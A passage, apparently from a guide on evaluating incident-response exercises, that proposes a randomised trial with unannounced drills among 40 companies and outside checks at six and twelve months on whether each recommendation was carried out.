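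The test described so far would show whether a contact list helps, but not whether taking part in an exercise does. To test that, the organisers could recruit 40 companies and choose 20 at random to hold the exercise now, while the others wait six months. After three months, the organisers would send all 40 an unannounced drill message about a different incident and record how long each company takes to reach the right person. This would measure performance in a later exercise rather than a real incident, but a drill is much closer to a real incident than a satisfaction survey is. The companies that waited would still get their exercise, so they would lose little by agreeing.

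The organisers should then track what happens to the recommendations. Each one needs a person responsible, a deadline and a check that an outsider could carry out. "The duty officer answers this number within ten minutes, at any hour" can be checked this way, but "Improve contact with regulators" is too vague, because anyone could claim to have made progress on it. Someone from outside the company should carry out each check after six months and again after twelve, and record whether the fix works, doesn't work, or was dropped for a stated reason. Dropping a recommendation can be right, since some proposals from a two-hour exercise will look foolish a month later.

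The company publishes the totals, including the failures. If nobody answers the duty officer's phone at either check, the next exercise should start with someone calling it.
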